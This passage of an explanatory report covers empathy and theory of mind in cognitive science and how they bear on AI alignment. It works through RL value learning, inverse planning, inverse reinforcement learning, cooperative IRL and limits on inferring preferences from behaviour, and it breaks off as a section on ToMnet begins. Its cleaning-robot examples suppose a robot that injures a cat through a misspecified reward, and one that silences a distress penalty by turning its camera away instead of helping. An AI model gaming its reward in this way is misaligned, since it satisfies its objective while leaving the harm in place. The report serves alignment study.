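# Empathy and theory of mind in reinforcement-learning agents, and what cognitive science offers AI alignment

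## What empathy, theory of mind and reinforcement learning are

Researchers use the word "empathy" for the capacity to understand what another individual feels, to share some of that feeling, or to care about it. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an RL agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Some alignment researchers hope that an RL agent with some form of empathy would do less harm to those around it.

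*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for cleaning a room but forgets to specify that it should not vacuum up the cat. The robot's reward has no term for the cat, so injuring the cat does not lower the reward. AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for hitting the cat, but the robot could also hit a hamster or a visitor's baby, and a list of penalties only covers what the designer thought of. This leaves the question of what would make the robot spare the cat for the cat's sake.

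### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) divides time into steps. At each step the agent, such as a cleaning robot, is in some state s (where the robot stands, where the dust lies) and takes an action a (move left, switch on the brush). The world then moves to a new state s′, and the reward function, a rule the designer supplies, gives the agent a number r for what just happened.

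The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 one step after that.

Since most actions pay off only later, the agent needs an estimate of what each state is worth. The value function V(s) is that estimate, the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward. Many agents learn Q(s, a) instead, the value of taking action a in state s, because it lets them compare actions directly. An agent starts with poor estimates and improves them by temporal-difference (TD) learning:

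V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The bracket contains the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the agent had predicted. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this difference the agent corrects in one step. Suppose the robot's value estimates are 4 for the doorway and 6 for the living room, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It rolls from the doorway into the living room and picks up some dust for a reward of 1. The reward plus the discounted value of the living room is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 2.4 more than predicted, so the new value of the doorway is 4 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 4.24. Over many thousands of such steps, value spreads backward from the places where reward occurs to the places that lead there.

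If the cat is asleep on the direct route to a pile of dust worth 10, going straight ahead gets the robot to the dust on its third step, which makes that route worth 8.1. Going around the cat takes five steps and is worth about 6.6. A well-trained robot goes straight ahead because it counts only its own reward, not out of malice or by mistake. The same rule also shrinks any value estimate that reward never supports, so training might erase empathy that an agent had picked up by accident.

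Robots might go round the cat for different reasons. One is penalised for collisions and treats the cat as it would a vase. Another has learned that cats scratch sensors and is protecting its own. A third has an objective that includes the cat's welfare. In the living room, their behaviour would look the same. If the cat were shut in a cupboard, where the robots could not collide with it and it could not scratch them, only the third robot would have a reason to open the door, and it would do so only if it could work out that the cat wanted to come out.

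### Understanding, sharing and caring

The cupboard example separates two abilities that everyday talk lumps together as empathy. Psychologists have long made similar distinctions, though not always in the same places, and Newen (2026) notes in *Animal empathy reconsidered* that the field still has no common definition of empathy. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) offer a workable division in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, drawing on cognitive science to distinguish three facets. Cognitive empathy means inferring another's mental state. It is close to theory of mind, and this report uses the two terms interchangeably. Affective empathy means coming to feel, or to register in one's own state, something like what the other feels. Empathic concern is the motive to improve the other's welfare.

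Understanding a feeling, sharing it and being concerned for the person who has it don't always occur together. A con man may know exactly how lonely his victim is without sharing the loneliness or caring about it. A newborn who cries because other babies are crying shares a feeling without understanding whose it is. Someone who calmly sends money to flood victims may be concerned for them while feeling very little of their fear. Claus Lamm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, said at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) that empathy goes along with helping on average, but is not inherently moral and does not automatically move anyone to help.

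People may understand others in more than one way, and the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes two long-standing accounts. According to the "theory-theory", people reason about others from something like a set of rules or a causal model of how minds work. According to the simulation account, they imagine being in the other person's position and see what they themselves would think or want there. Simulation is a form of perspective-taking, and it works only to the extent that the other person resembles them.

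### Do the parts come apart in people?

If understanding another's distress always led to sharing it and feeling concern, an engineer would need to build only the understanding. In *Two systems for empathy*, Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry tested this link by studying people with brain injuries. They compared 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the frontal lobes), 8 with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus (a fold on the side of the frontal lobe), 11 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 34 healthy people. Everyone filled in an empathy questionnaire, named emotions from photographs of eyes, and followed stories in which one character is wrong about what another thinks.

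The patients with ventromedial damage did badly on the stories and reported little perspective-taking, with a mean score of −2.5 on a scale from −14 to 14, against 5.1 for the healthy group. Their recognition of emotions was normal. The patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus showed the reverse: they scored normally on the stories and on perspective-taking, but had poor recognition of emotions and reduced emotional empathy. Psychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single deficit, which might only mean that one task was harder than the other.

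The groups were small, though, and most of the patients had closed head injuries, which can cause damage that a scan doesn't show. The emotional score is also a problem because it averaged concern for others with the respondent's own discomfort in tense situations, and only the discomfort scale set the inferior frontal patients apart from everyone else. The study is therefore good evidence that understanding and emotional response can fail separately, but it provides little evidence about whether concern can fail by itself.

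Later work has also made the division of roles between brain regions less clear. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which the earlier study tied to understanding, affects feeling and conduct too. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which patients with this damage had weaker bodily reactions to pictures of people in pain. In one experiment it describes, participants overheard a partner talk about a personal tragedy and then divided money with partners. Healthy participants gave more to partners they thought were suffering, but the patients did not.

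Scheffer and colleagues then asked whether such patients are unable to empathise or just disinclined to. In 40 trials, 13 patients chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. Choosing the first deck meant attending to the child's feelings, and choosing the second meant describing the child's appearance. The patients chose the first deck 47% of the time, against 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy participants, and the groups did not differ reliably. The researchers had expected the patients to avoid that deck. The result suggests that people can lose much of the ability to empathise and keep the inclination, but this was a laboratory task with few patients, and willingness to think about a child's feelings is not the same as a motive to help the child.

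Psychopathy is the usual example of the opposite case, in which people understand others' feelings well but do not share them, though this account is too simple. It would explain how some people with psychopathy charm and manipulate others, and some evidence fits it. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, prisoners' scores for reading emotions from eyes bore almost no relation to their psychopathy scores (a correlation of 0.09 with the total on the standard checklist). But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, that found deficits in both understanding and sharing, with the deficit in sharing only slightly larger.

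*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes an experiment by Meffert and colleagues that may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scanned the brains of adults with and without psychopathy while they watched clips of a hand being hurt, and again while they felt comparable pain themselves. When they simply watched, the participants with psychopathy showed less overlap than the others between the brain activity for seeing pain and for feeling it. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip felt, the overlap rose to about the level of the comparison group. Inferring a mental habit from brain scans is somewhat speculative, but if the inference is right, these people had a capacity that they did not use unless someone asked, and a test that included such an instruction would have missed the problem. Testing an artificial agent by instructing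 it to consider others could miss the same problem.

Autism is often described as the opposite of psychopathy, with a reduced ability to understand other people's feelings but an intact ability to share them, as in the review *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher at the University of Kent, objected at the National Academies workshop that non-autistic people also struggle to read the emotions of autistic people. In his view, much of the difficulty comes from the difference between the two kinds of mind, as one would expect if people understand others partly by consulting themselves. An artificial agent would differ from any human much more than two humans differ from each other.

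### How the parts develop

Children acquire these abilities at different ages, which is further evidence that the abilities are distinct. The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, and its best-known version has two characters, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The task has to involve a false belief because a child who ignored Sally's mind could pass a true-belief version just by pointing to the marble.

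Wimmer and Perner introduced false-belief tasks in 1983 and found that four-year-olds could solve them. According to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, children begin to grasp false beliefs at three to four, but the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six.

Researchers disagree about whether infants grasp something similar long before they can answer questions. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* summarises a study in which Onishi and Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor whose toy had moved while she was away. The infants looked longer, as if surprised, when she searched in the toy's real location than when she searched where she had left it. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked in advance towards where a mistaken person would reach. Their results came from 20 infants, ten in each condition, according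 to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*.

Several attempts to replicate these results have failed. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two experiments with two- and three-year-olds. The children did not look reliably to the correct side in either experiment, and on one measure they favoured the wrong side. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds a set of non-verbal tasks and replicated neither the anticipatory-looking result nor the one based on interaction with an adult. Verbal false-belief findings, by contrast, replicate well. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) tested 18-month-olds and also failed to reproduce the looking-time effect. They suggested that children of this age may track whether someone knows a fact without representing what a mistaken person believes.

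Even that more modest ability is hard to demonstrate. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* tested it across many laboratories. The 703 adults moved their eyes differently depending on whether the person they were watching knew where something was. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the difference the researchers had predicted, though they may have had the ability without showing it. However, Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) found evidence of early belief tracking with a new task that gives each child many trials. For now, the evidence for infants is not as solid as the result from verbal tests at about age four.

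Children start helping others well before age four. In experiments by Felix Warneken, which the National Academies workshop discussed, an adult pretended to struggle with tasks such as picking up a dropped object or opening a door. By 18 months, toddlers in a range of cultures helped unprompted, even when helping took effort and earned them nothing. Chimpanzees did much the same in similar tasks. After children had been rewarded for helping, they helped less when no reward was offered, which Warneken and his colleague Michael Tomasello took as a sign that the original motive came from within. This is some evidence against expecting rewards for helpful acts to produce a helpful disposition, but a toddler is not an RL agent, so the comparison should carry little weight.

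These toddlers understood what the adult was trying to do, although they could not yet have passed the Sally-Anne test. Useful help therefore does not require a full theory of mind, at least when the other person's goal is easy to see. It is less clear why the toddlers help. A child who hands back a dropped pen may care about the adult, or may like to see an interrupted action finished.

### The perception-action account and the mirror-neuron dispute

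The perception-action account, which Preston and de Waal set out in *Empathy* (2002), is an influential explanation of how another's pain can come to matter to an observer. It holds that perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, which then triggers bodily responses. For example, seeing someone wince activates some of the same processes that produce the observer's own wince. The observer understands the other's pain through its own pain system, so it needs no separate theory of what pain is.

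Brain imaging gives the account some support. The anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex become active both when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. This overlap is weak evidence by itself, because functional imaging measures blood flow, and one region can serve two different functions. Lamm's group therefore gave volunteers a placebo that they believed was a painkiller. It reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person's pain, and a drug that blocks the body's opioid system cancelled the effect. This suggests that feeling pain and empathizing with it share some mechanisms as well as brain regions.

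People who have never felt pain are harder for the account to explain. *Walking a fine line* describes work by Danziger and colleagues on congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition in which a person cannot feel pain from birth. When these patients saw others in pain, the same two brain areas responded as in other people, even though the patients had no pain of their own to replay. Perhaps observer and sufferer share something more general, such as alarm or unpleasantness, which the patients do know from their own lives. That would make the account consistent with the finding, but also vaguer.

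A version of the account based on mirror neurons has fared worse. These are brain cells, first discovered in monkeys, that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. For some years, many scientists thought they were the basis of empathy and of understanding others' intentions. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, for example, concluded that the mirror system is essential to emotional empathy because their most impaired patients often had damage to one part of the inferior frontal gyrus, where humans are thought to have mirror neurons. But such damage also destroys other types of cells, so the finding cannot establish that losing mirror neurons caused the impairment.

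In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur review a decade of later work. They conclude that brain areas with mirror neurons help people tell one observed movement from another, such as two types of grip, but do not help them work out what the person moving intends. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* explains Heyes's view that the cells form after birth rather than having evolved for reading minds. In her account, they form when someone repeatedly performs an action and sees it at the same time, as when people dance together or a parent imitates a baby. Because experience forms these cells so easily, it can also retrain them.

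None of this refutes the perception-action account, which needs only some overlap between how a brain handles its own states and how it handles those of others. But it does mean that a proposal for artificial agents should not cite mirror neurons as proof that evolution solved the problem with one kind of cell. If Heyes is right about learning, an artificial network might acquire this overlap through ordinary training, and further training might remove it.

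### Predicting, caring and helping

What happens between the robot and the cat depends on the answers to three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

To predict what others will do, an agent needs some model of them. The robot needs to represent that the cat bolts from noise, cannot open a cupboard and wants to get out. If it assumes that cats are like itself, it will make mistakes wherever they differ, and might conclude that the cat wants to be near a charging point.

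An RL agent cares about another agent, in a fairly exact sense, if the other's outcomes enter its own objective. Albarracin and colleagues express this as a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of the objective that belongs to the other, and keep it separate from the component that predicts what the other will do. At λ = 0, a robot could predict a cat's every movement and use that knowledge only to keep the cat out of its way.

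An agent's response to another's distress may not help the one in distress. A person who cannot bear to see someone in pain can find relief by tending to the sufferer or by leaving the room. Similarly, a robot that registers the distress of a cat trapped in a cupboard as a penalty to itself can reduce that penalty by opening the cupboard or by turning its camera to the wall. Even a robot that gives great weight to the cat's safety might decide that the cat is safest in the cupboard and keep the door shut.

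## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Before a robot opens the cupboard to let the cat out, it has to infer that the cat wants to come out, using only the cat's behaviour. Scratching at the door might mean that the cat wants to leave, smells a mouse or is sharpening its claws. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer sees the actions and works out which goals would have led a planner to choose them. Since several goals can produce the same action, the observer assigns a probability to each goal and is rarely certain of one.

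### Planning in reverse

The observer needs a model of how the other agent chooses. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents are roughly rational, meaning that they usually take the better option and sometimes take a worse one. If Q(a, g) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g, then

P(a | g) ∝ exp(βQ(a, g))

To turn the Q-values into probabilities, the observer computes exp(βQ) for every available action and divides each result by the total. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

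Bayes' rule then converts the probability of an action given a goal into the probability of a goal given an action:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

P(g) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought the goal was before the agent moved.

Suppose the cat is standing in a corridor with its food bowl three squares to the left (goal A) and its bed three squares to the right (goal B), and each step gives a reward of −1. If the cat wants food, a step left has a value of −3, because the cat reaches the bowl in three steps. A step right has a value of −5, because the cat must then walk four squares back to the bowl. If it wants its bed, the two values are swapped. Before the cat moves, the robot assigns each goal a probability of 1/2.

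The cat steps left. With β = 1, a hungry cat does this with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88, and a sleepy cat with probability 0.12. The priors are equal, so the probability that the cat wants food rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step left brings it to 0.98. The robot can also predict the cat's next move by averaging over the goals. After the first step, the chance of another step left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

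With β = 0.1, the same first step raises the probability of food to only 0.55, because a cat this erratic often goes the wrong way. The robot would need ten such steps to become as confident as it does after one step at β = 1. An observer will therefore infer a goal from aimless wandering if it sets β too high, and learn almost nothing from a cat heading straight for its goal if it sets β too low.

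### How closely the model matches people

Baker and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments with volunteers at MIT. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal by one or more routes, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

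The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a rule of thumb. In one version the alien had a single fixed goal, in another its goal could change along the way, and in the third it could make a stop on the way to its final goal. The rule of thumb used only the alien's latest step and treated whatever it had moved towards as its goal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

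| Model | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged afterwards | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of inverse planning matched people's judgments very closely in each experiment. But in the first experiment the rule of thumb did nearly as well, because on most paths the latest step points at the goal. The evidence for inverse planning comes mainly from mazes designed to distinguish the two. In some of them, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to place B, but the alien walked round the wall. Its latest steps then pointed equally towards A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely, since an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The inverse planning models made the same inference from the whole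 path, whereas the rule of thumb gave the two places about equal ratings.

No single model fitted best in all three experiments. The changing-goal model fitted best in the first two, and only the model with a stop on the way did well in the third. The researchers also tuned β separately to each experiment's judgements, with best values of 2.0, 0.5 and 5.0. They used cross-validation, which scores a model on data kept out of the tuning, so the high correlations are not just the result of having more settings to adjust. The study is good evidence that people interpret movement by assuming roughly efficient planning, but weaker evidence about which goals they consider. It tested a few dozen volunteers on mazes, after telling them that the dot was an intelligent being.

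### When the other agent is mistaken

All three versions assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. Cats and people are often wrong about where things are, and a robot that overlooks this can conclude the opposite of what is true.

Suppose someone swaps the cat's bowl and bed while the cat is outside, so the food is now on the right and the bed on the left. The cat comes back and steps left. A robot that assumes the cat knows about the swap concludes, with probability 0.88, that the cat wants its bed. A robot that knows the cat missed the swap concludes with the same confidence that it wants food and is going to where the bowl used to be. Both robots use the same formula, but the second calculates Q for the world as the cat believes it to be. This is a numerical version of the Sally-Anne test. The first robot would leave the cat to nap, while the second would show it where the food is.

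If the robot cannot tell whether the cat saw the swap, it has to infer the goal and the belief together. Suppose it starts by giving all four combinations of goal and belief the same probability. After the cat steps left, the probability is 0.44 that it is hungry and mistaken, 0.44 that it is sleepy and well informed, and 0.06 for each of the other two combinations. The robot has learned which goal probably goes with which belief, but the overall probability of hunger is still 0.50.

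Extra evidence about either the cat's hunger or whether it saw the swap lets the robot tell which explanation is more likely. If the robot was already 90% sure that the cat missed the swap, the step raises the probability that the cat is hungry to 0.80. If the robot was already 90% sure that the cat was hungry, the step raises the probability that the cat missed the swap to 0.80.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people infer someone's desires and beliefs together from their behaviour. In one scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck, but he walks past it and looks behind a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and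 had wrongly expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though no such truck appeared in the scene. The paper's model produced the same inference.

Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knows the truth reached 0.72 for desires but −0.02 for beliefs. Another version, which assumed that walking takes no effort, reached only 0.10 for beliefs. An observer can learn from a detour because the student would not make the extra effort without a reason.

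A rule of thumb based on the direction of movement again did about as well as the full model on one measure, scoring 0.77 for beliefs, but it scored only 0.62 for desires. It did worse in a second experiment, in which people could not see the food carts and had to work out where they were from the path of someone looking for them. The full model scored 0.91 and the rule of thumb 0.61, even after the researchers had refitted the rule's weights. Just matching movements to likely goals can thus work well in simple scenes, but it works less well when the task changes.

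The researchers built 78 scenarios and left out five in which the path made no sense for a rational agent. This was reasonable for a test of how people read sensible behaviour. But it means the close fit is little evidence of how people interpret behaviour that looks irrational, which matters a good deal for the limit discussed below.

Inverse planning needs little data because its designers build in the assumption that agents act rationally. By contrast, ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict agents' behaviour, needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, according to a critique cited in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

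### From goals to reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes the same inference over a larger set of possibilities. An ordinary RL agent receives a reward function and learns how to behave. An IRL algorithm receives the behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the goal g in the formulas above becomes a reward function R:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

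Besides specifying a destination, a reward function can assign a value to food, a penalty to wet floors and a larger penalty to dogs. An observer can estimate these from the trade-offs an agent makes. Suppose a perfectly rational cat walks two extra steps to avoid a puddle. The penalty for crossing the puddle must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If the cat wades through another puddle because the way round would take six extra steps, the penalty for crossing is at most that of six steps. Watching the cat in more rooms narrows the range. Some ambiguity always remains, but part of it is harmless. For example, doubling every reward and penalty would not change what the cat prefers to do.

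IRL is attractive for alignment because a reward function can carry over to situations the demonstrator never faced. A robot that imitates a careful cleaner may copy the exact curve she steers around a sleeping cat, then run the cat over when it sleeps somewhere else. If the robot has inferred that she strongly wants to avoid hurting the cat, it has a reason to avoid the cat wherever it lies. In principle, IRL could also infer the shared values of a whole community from its behaviour, rather than one person's preferences.

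The inference again assumes that people mostly do what serves their ends. Mao and colleagues point out that people also act with incomplete information, limited reasoning ability and under time pressure, and that current methods do not account for these limits properly. IRL also does not specify what the robot should do with the reward function once it has one.

### A robot rewarded by someone else's reward

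A robot that infers a person's reward function from her behaviour should help her maximise it rather than adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone every morning and infers that she wants coffee. If the robot adopts her reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of for her.

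Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values, which it updates by watching her. The robot tries throughout to maximise the shared reward, and it learns about θ because it cannot do this well without knowing what she wants.

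In this limited sense, the robot has built-in concern for the human. In the notation of Albarracin and colleagues, it has λ = 1, because her reward is its whole objective. The designers gave it this objective, which does not come from its inference about her wishes.

This concern is also narrower than what people usually mean by the word. It extends only to the human in the game, so the robot has a reason to protect the cat only if her reward includes the cat's welfare. The robot doesn't share anyone's feelings. In the formal model, the robot's payoff is her actual reward by definition, but an engineer who trains a real system has to make that true.

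### Why a good teacher is not just an expert

The human has a reason to teach because both players gain when the robot understands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. The human values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

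Let θ be 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each would be worth 1.00. A robot that takes this as an expert's best move concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

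So the expert's choice is not always the best lesson, and standard IRL misses this because it assumes the person is acting as if no one were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstration also visited other rewarding areas, and it gave better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost because of its mistaken estimate.

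They also varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot's loss was smallest when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, the same path was optimal under many reward functions, so the teacher could not signal which one was hers.

In all these tests the teacher was a computed policy, not a person. The theory of optimal play assumes that the two players can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which the researchers call infeasible in practice. It also assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes, although Baker and colleagues had found that people readily explain someone's behaviour by supposing that the person's goal has changed.

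### Larger games and firmer guarantees

Cooperative IRL also requires a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem, where the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible reward functions. This is far easier than the general problem of two agents with private information, but the number of hidden states still grows quickly as human wishes become more varied.

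For years, researchers therefore kept to toy versions. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses the newer name "assistance games", reports that earlier work had about ten or fewer possible reward settings, small grid worlds and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings. No program could list them all, so the method borrows techniques developed for playing large games and modelling human behaviour. This increase in scale makes the approach a more serious candidate for assistants whose users could want almost anything.

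Theory has progressed more slowly. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), existing algorithms perform well in tests, but designing ones that provably learn to play optimally had remained an open problem. Computing the best joint strategy is intractable in general, even when the players want the same thing. The paper proposes learning rules for a subclass called communication games, in which one player learns more stably than the other.

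Neither advance corrects a robot's wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes. A robot could search 10⁴⁰⁰ reward functions flawlessly and still pick a bad one if its model of how people's wishes lead to their actions is wrong.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation does not remove this difficulty. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

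Behaviour never determines a unique split between an agent's goals and its way of planning. If the cat in the corridor wants food and is three squares from its bowl, a step left is worth −3 and a step right −5. A perfect planner chooses the higher value and goes left. If the cat instead hates food, the signs reverse, so a step left is worth 3 and a step right 5. A perverse planner, which always chooses the option it values least, also goes left. The two cats behave identically in every corridor and with every arrangement of bowls, so no further experiment can tell them apart. Yet a robot should fill the bowl to please the first cat and take it away to please the second.

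The formula for a roughly rational agent shows the same thing, because it contains β and Q only as the product βQ, and (−β) × (−Q) equals βQ. When Baker and colleagues took β to be positive, they assumed, rather than inferred from the dots' movements, that agents tend to go towards what they want. Nearly everyone would accept that assumption.

The problem extends beyond perverse planners. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. This is proved by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. An agent with no information about the planner therefore has no information about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever such an agent does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

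Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the perverse cat hypothesis, though it resolves similar problems in many other kinds of inference. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The perverse explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it adds two minus signs. Other absurd explanations are among the shortest of all, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that their only desire at every moment is to do exactly what they are doing.

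A sensible description of a person has to specify when people forget, procrastinate or fool themselves, and by how much, so it will probably be longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it, and their results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Even without this claim, the perverse explanation is a serious problem, because an observer who prefers simpler explanations has almost no reason to reject it.

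### Can cognitive science supply the missing assumptions?

The theorem does not rule out inferring preferences with the help of assumptions from elsewhere. A robot could start from what psychologists have found about how people err. As an example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose algorithms infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overweighting the present. Evans and colleagues also showed that without a model of these biases, repeated errors can distort the inference, because an observer who expects only random slips mistakes a regular error for a preference.

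Suppose someone can spend money on a takeaway tonight, which is worth 4 to her, or keep it for a trip two days later, which is worth 10. She discounts the future hyperbolically, which means, in a common model of impatience, that she divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Tonight, the takeaway is worth 4 and the trip 10/3, or 3.3, so she orders the takeaway. Ten days earlier, the takeaway was worth 4/11, or 0.36, and the trip 10/13, or 0.77, so she planned to save. An agent with the constant discount factor γ of standard RL would never reverse its preference in this way.

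A robot that assumes her only mistakes are random will see her order takeaways week after week and conclude that she values them more than trips. A robot that knows about hyperbolic discounting, and has seen her plans as well as her purchases, can recover the original values of 4 and 10. The reply works to this extent, since a fact from psychology keeps the robot from being misled by her behaviour.

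But a third robot could explain the same behaviour as a change of mind. On this account, she wanted the trip when she made the plan and the takeaway when she was hungry, and she made no mistake. This kind of explanation fitted people's judgements best in two of the three maze experiments. The second robot would help her save, while the third would order the food. A psychologist who calls the takeaway a lapse is assuming that the plan should count as what she wants. Psychological data can show how often her choices depart from her plans, but cannot settle which of the two should count.

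Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments normative assumptions. They doubt that existing research provides them in a usable form, and their evidence is fairly convincing. In one experiment, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. Everyone can agree that this is an error, but to correct for it, a robot would need to know how large the effect is for each person and product, and it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In other cases, people disagree about what the error is. Participants who were asked about a well-known puzzle in choosing between gambles differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

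The theorem also applies when the robot asks people what they want. An answer is also behaviour, and the robot cannot learn from it without a model of how honest and self-aware the speaker is. Armstrong and Mindermann note that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change the values people report.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes constantly and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that humans share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. Studies like those of Baker and colleagues could help identify these assumptions, since they measure what people assume when they watch someone act. A robot that used the same assumptions would probably avoid absurd interpretations, such as that the cat hates food. But it would also repeat people's habitual mistakes about one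 another, and the assumptions would not settle cases like the takeaway, where people disagree about which wish to respect.

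## Neural networks that learn to model other agents

The robot in the corridor used a theory of how cats choose, supplied by its designers, to work out that the cat wanted food. A neural network can instead learn such a theory from examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually to improve the program's outputs. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an early network that learns to model other agents, and trained it on observations of many agents.

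ToMnet is an older system that worked only in small grid worlds, and most recent tests of machine theory of mind concern language models. But its experiments are simple enough to show that an observer can predict behaviour correctly without representing a mind, which is also a problem for the later tests.

### How ToMnet works

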